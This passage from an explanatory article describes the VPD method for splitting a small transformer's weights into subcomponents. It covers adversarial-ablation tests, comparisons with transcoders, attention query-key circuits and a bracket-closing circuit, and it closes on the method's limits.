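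The network that predicts importance has about 540 million parameters, judging from its listed dimensions, while the model it describes has 67 million. It reads all of the model's activations, including those at later tokens, and nothing in the method explains how it reaches its predictions. With so much information, it could in principle select a special set of weights for each input that yields the right answer. The main safeguard against this is the requirement that the output survive other ablations.

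### Why any combination must be removable

The strict requirement rules out pieces that cancel each other, like the two neurons with contributions of +1 and −1 in the earlier example. It should also prevent the kind of feature splitting seen in large SAEs.

Suppose a network uses a single weight of 1 for both French and German text. A bad decomposition could split it into a "French" piece of 1, a "German" piece of 1 and a third piece of −1. On French text, only the French piece counts as important. Deleting the other two leaves a weight of 1, so the decomposition passes the ordinary test. It fails the strict test because deleting only the third piece raises the weight to 2, and deleting only the German piece lowers it to 0.

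At the extreme, a decomposition could be a lookup table with a separate set of weights for every training input. Each set would reproduce the output for its own input exactly, and one extra piece would make the total correct. Someone could build this table without looking inside the network, and it would explain nothing. It would also pass the ordinary test and fail the strict one.

Bushnaq and colleagues checked for feature splitting by giving VPD between half and four times its usual number of subcomponents. VPD used 6,500 to 7,000 of them each time, while the number of features transcoders used grew roughly in line with the size of their dictionary. In a separate test, 57 per cent of the features in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a transcoder eight times as large, compared with 2.7 per cent for VPD over the same range of sizes. This second result is less convincing,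 because subcomponents from different VPD runs often have no close match at all.

Strict removability also lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs. Let $S_1$ be the subcomponents that input $x_1$ needs and $S_2$ those that $x_2$ needs. From the point of view of $x_1$, the additional members of $S_2$ are unimportant subcomponents that happen to be left on, so

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2).$$

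Researchers who prune parameter components could explain bracket-closing prompts one at a time and combine the explanations into a general account of bracket closing. Ordinary pruning doesn't guarantee that the explanations can be combined, because the nodes in one prompt's circuit may interfere with those in another's.

### A small language model

The team applied VPD to a four-layer transformer that they had trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. After VPD's training, 9,972 of these were still in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them, or 2.1 per cent, at each token position.

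The model's loss on new text shows how much of its ability remains after different ablations. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents cut by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
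| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

If the unimportant subcomponents didn't matter, the second, third and fourth rows would be the same. Random masks leave about half of each fully unimportant subcomponent in place, and the loss rises further when that half is also removed. The 205 subcomponents therefore omit something the model uses, though VPD doesn't train directly for the case where all the others are missing.

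To compare VPD with transcoders, the team replaced all four MLP blocks at once with each method's sparse version. VPD increased the loss less at the same level of sparsity, whether they counted active units per matrix, active units per block or active parameters. But the comparison favoured VPD because it was trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to copy each block's activations.

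When they trained the transcoders on the final output as well, VPD lost its overall lead. The best result depended on what each transcoder received as input:

- With the original model's activations as input, separate transcoders with 16 active features per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.
- When transcoders trained this way received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders, they raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5.
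- VPD's increase stayed between about 0.32 and 0.42 in both conditions, and also when the team replaced only one block at a time.

The transcoders had evidently learned to work under one set of conditions rather than to imitate each block. This supports the claim that VPD stays closer to the original computation, but it doesn't make VPD the more accurate substitute in every setting. The team did not compare VPD with neurons, although Arora and colleagues had found that neurons give circuits as small as those made of learned features.

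VPD's subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the features of transcoders trained in the usual way, but only after the team ignored importances below 0.1. In the test, a language model was given several passages on which a unit was active and one on which it was not, and had to pick out the odd one.

### One query behind several heads

Attention is where weight pieces differ most from the usual units. A head scores an earlier token by comparing a query from the current token with a key from the earlier one. The query matrices of a layer's heads can be joined into one large matrix, so a subcomponent has a single reading direction $V_c$ but a separate slice $U_c^h$ of its writing direction for each head $h$. Apart from scaling, the score that head $h$ gives to position $s$ from position $t$ is

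$$z^h_{t,s} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (V_c \cdot x_t)\,\big(U_c^h \cdot R_{t-s}\,U_{c'}^h\big)\,(V_{c'} \cdot x_s).$$

Here $c$ runs over query subcomponents and $c'$ over key subcomponents. The vectors $x_t$ and $x_s$ are the activations at the two positions, and the matrix $R_{t-s}$ depends only on the distance between them. Each pair of subcomponents adds its own term to the score, so a researcher can remove one pair and leave the rest.

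Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to the second layer, which has six heads, 15 query subcomponents in use and 48 key subcomponents. One head puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token, and others also attend more to recent tokens. The largest query subcomponent matters at 96.7 per cent of positions and the largest key subcomponent at 99.8 per cent. In several heads, these two interact most strongly at short distances.

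Ablating that query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing only the interaction between the two subcomponents had a similar effect on individual prompts. Ablating any other query subcomponent made no noticeable difference. Deleting heads instead would have meant finding several of them and also removing whatever else they do.

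This experiment shows that the heads depend on a common direction in the residual stream, but not that they depend on one another. If two heads use the same information to form their queries, one subcomponent can serve both, and the importance loss counts one subcomponent instead of two. VPD therefore favours subcomponents that span heads, even if each head could perform the computation alone. Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term "attention head superposition" for layers that carry out more computations than they have heads, and they do not claim to have found it here. The heads seem to read somewhat different information from the recent tokens, but the evidence for this is weak because the overlap between what they read was close to what chance would produce.

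The query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, line breaks and some common words. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, often over longer distances, so the label "previous-token query" would be too narrow. Deleting the whole query subcomponent would disturb both behaviours, which makes the query-key pair the better unit to keep or discard here.

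In another pair, which depends more on the text, the query subcomponent is active on linking verbs such as "is" and "seems" but usually matters only when "it", "there" or "here" came before. Without one of those words, the query has no suitable key to match, so a researcher can delete the query subcomponent even though it is highly active. The pair is a crude detector and sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Most of its weight lies in one head and a smaller part in another, so not every subcomponent is spread across many heads.

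### Fourteen pieces or 158

The pruning test greatly affects the size of a circuit. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues looked twice for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction, once with an ordinary pruning test and once with random and adversarial ablations of the subcomponents left out.

The ordinary test kept 14 subcomponents, which predict ">" correctly when everything else is off. In their main path, MLP subcomponents in the first layer process the opening bracket, attention in the third layer carries the information to "v", and MLP subcomponents in the last two layers raise the probability of ">". The prediction fails completely under adversarial ablation. The stricter search kept 158 subcomponents, about 11 times as many.

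One test on the larger graph, which has 158 pieces, shows that ordinary pruning can miss an important step. In the intact model, removing the second layer's attention outputs at "v" cuts the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. When the researchers removed the same outputs from the graph, the probability was still almost 1 under an ordinary test, but it dropped to 0.021 under adversarial ablation.

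The two attention layers work partly in sequence. The second layer brings information about the opening bracket to "v", which helps trigger a third-layer query for an opening delimiter. Removing the third layer's attention outputs lowered the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raised that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicted a closing bracket but could no longer identify the right kind.

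Not every joint deletion in this circuit reveals a hidden interaction. Removing one important MLP subcomponent lowers the probability of ">" to 0.158, removing another lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. In log-odds, the separate drops are 1.86 and 1.32 and the joint drop is 3.22, so the two effects are almost exactly additive.

Bushnaq and colleagues do not give an overall adversarial score for the 158-piece graph, so it is unclear how well it withstands the test it was built for. They do give one for a similar graph, which explains why the model continues "The princess lost" with "her":

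| Weights used | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.586 |
| 6 subcomponents, all others off | 0.895 |
| 6 subcomponents, adversarial ablation | below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents, all others off | 1.000 |
| 150 subcomponents, adversarial ablation | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents do better than the whole model because pruning has also removed the paths that favour other words. They are still informative. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female to the next position, and two encode that the verb "lost" is often followed by a pronoun. The six also work when "lady" replaces "princess". They are enough to produce the answer, as are some of the circuits Drori found in sparse models, but they don't explain how the intact model arrives at 0.586.

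The larger graphs are harder to read. The researchers traced the main paths in each and did not try to explain all 150 or 158 subcomponents. A similar graph for "The prince lost" has 160 subcomponents, 95 of which appear at the same positions in the princess graph. Even in a very small model, then, a faithful circuit for one word is almost too large for a person to describe.

### Changing one piece by hand

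Editing a subcomponent is another way to test whether it does what its label suggests. Bushnaq and colleagues chose an MLP subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They changed its writing direction to promote the letter "o", which turns the emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked as intended, with some side effects on other text.

For comparison, the researchers used LoRA, a standard technique, to train a small adjustment to the same matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA caused fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby text but more on text in general. With 947 examples, it caused fewer in both. The researchers chose emoticons because the model has several subcomponents devoted to them, so the edit shows that a label can be accurate enough to act on in a favourable case.

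### How much robustness to demand

VPD does not fully meet its own requirement. The next table shows how far the adversary can move the predictions away from the original model's by ablating only subcomponents that VPD classifies as unimportant.

| Steps the adversary takes | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the ablated model is much worse than uniform guessing. The guarantee that explanations combine depends on robustness to this kind of ablation, and Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether the present decomposition is robust enough.

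However, perfect robustness would be the wrong goal if the network uses superposition. Circuits that share neurons always interfere a little, and these small effects largely cancel. An adversary could delete only the circuits whose effects have the same sign, so that the remaining effects add up, as in the earlier example of 20,000 neurons with tiny opposing effects. Nearly every inactive circuit would then be important on every input under the strict definition, and the explanation would have to include nearly the whole network.

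To avoid this, the team limits the adversary. In the test above, it must use the same values of $r$ for a whole batch of text, as in the stricter test proposed for Drori's circuits. That isn't possible when they prune for a single prompt, so there the adversary may choose masks only for subcomponents that the full model needs somewhere on the prompt, and the other masks are random. These compromises are reasonable, but they make "unimportant" depend on how strong the adversary is and what it may change. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring enough robustness for the ablations a researcher might realistically perform. They have no precise standard for this, so the figure of 158 subcomponents depends partly on the search settings.

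The decomposition also varies between runs. When the team repeated VPD from different random starting points, the most similar reading or writing directions in two runs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.28 for whole subcomponents. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81 (0.61 for cross-layer transcoders), but those trained on the final output scored slightly lower than VPD's directions. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, two teams could keep different subcomponents for the same behaviour without either being wrong.

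The graphs are incomplete explanations. An edge uses a gradient to measure how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular prompt. It doesn't specify how to compute the second from the first, so nobody could run the graph in place of the model. The MLP neurons are the hardest part because each can combine many subcomponents nonlinearly. Early measurements suggest that most pairs of subcomponents interact little at the neurons, but the measurements don't show how those interactions affect the output.

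All of these results come from one small language model, and mostly from the people who developed the methods. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey co-wrote all three papers, including the comparisons with transcoders. Earlier work applied SPD to a toy model of induction and to a single layer of GPT-2 small, but Bushnaq and colleagues say it did not test whether the results withstood adversarial ablation. The team has published its code, so other researchers can run that test on models and behaviours it did not choose.
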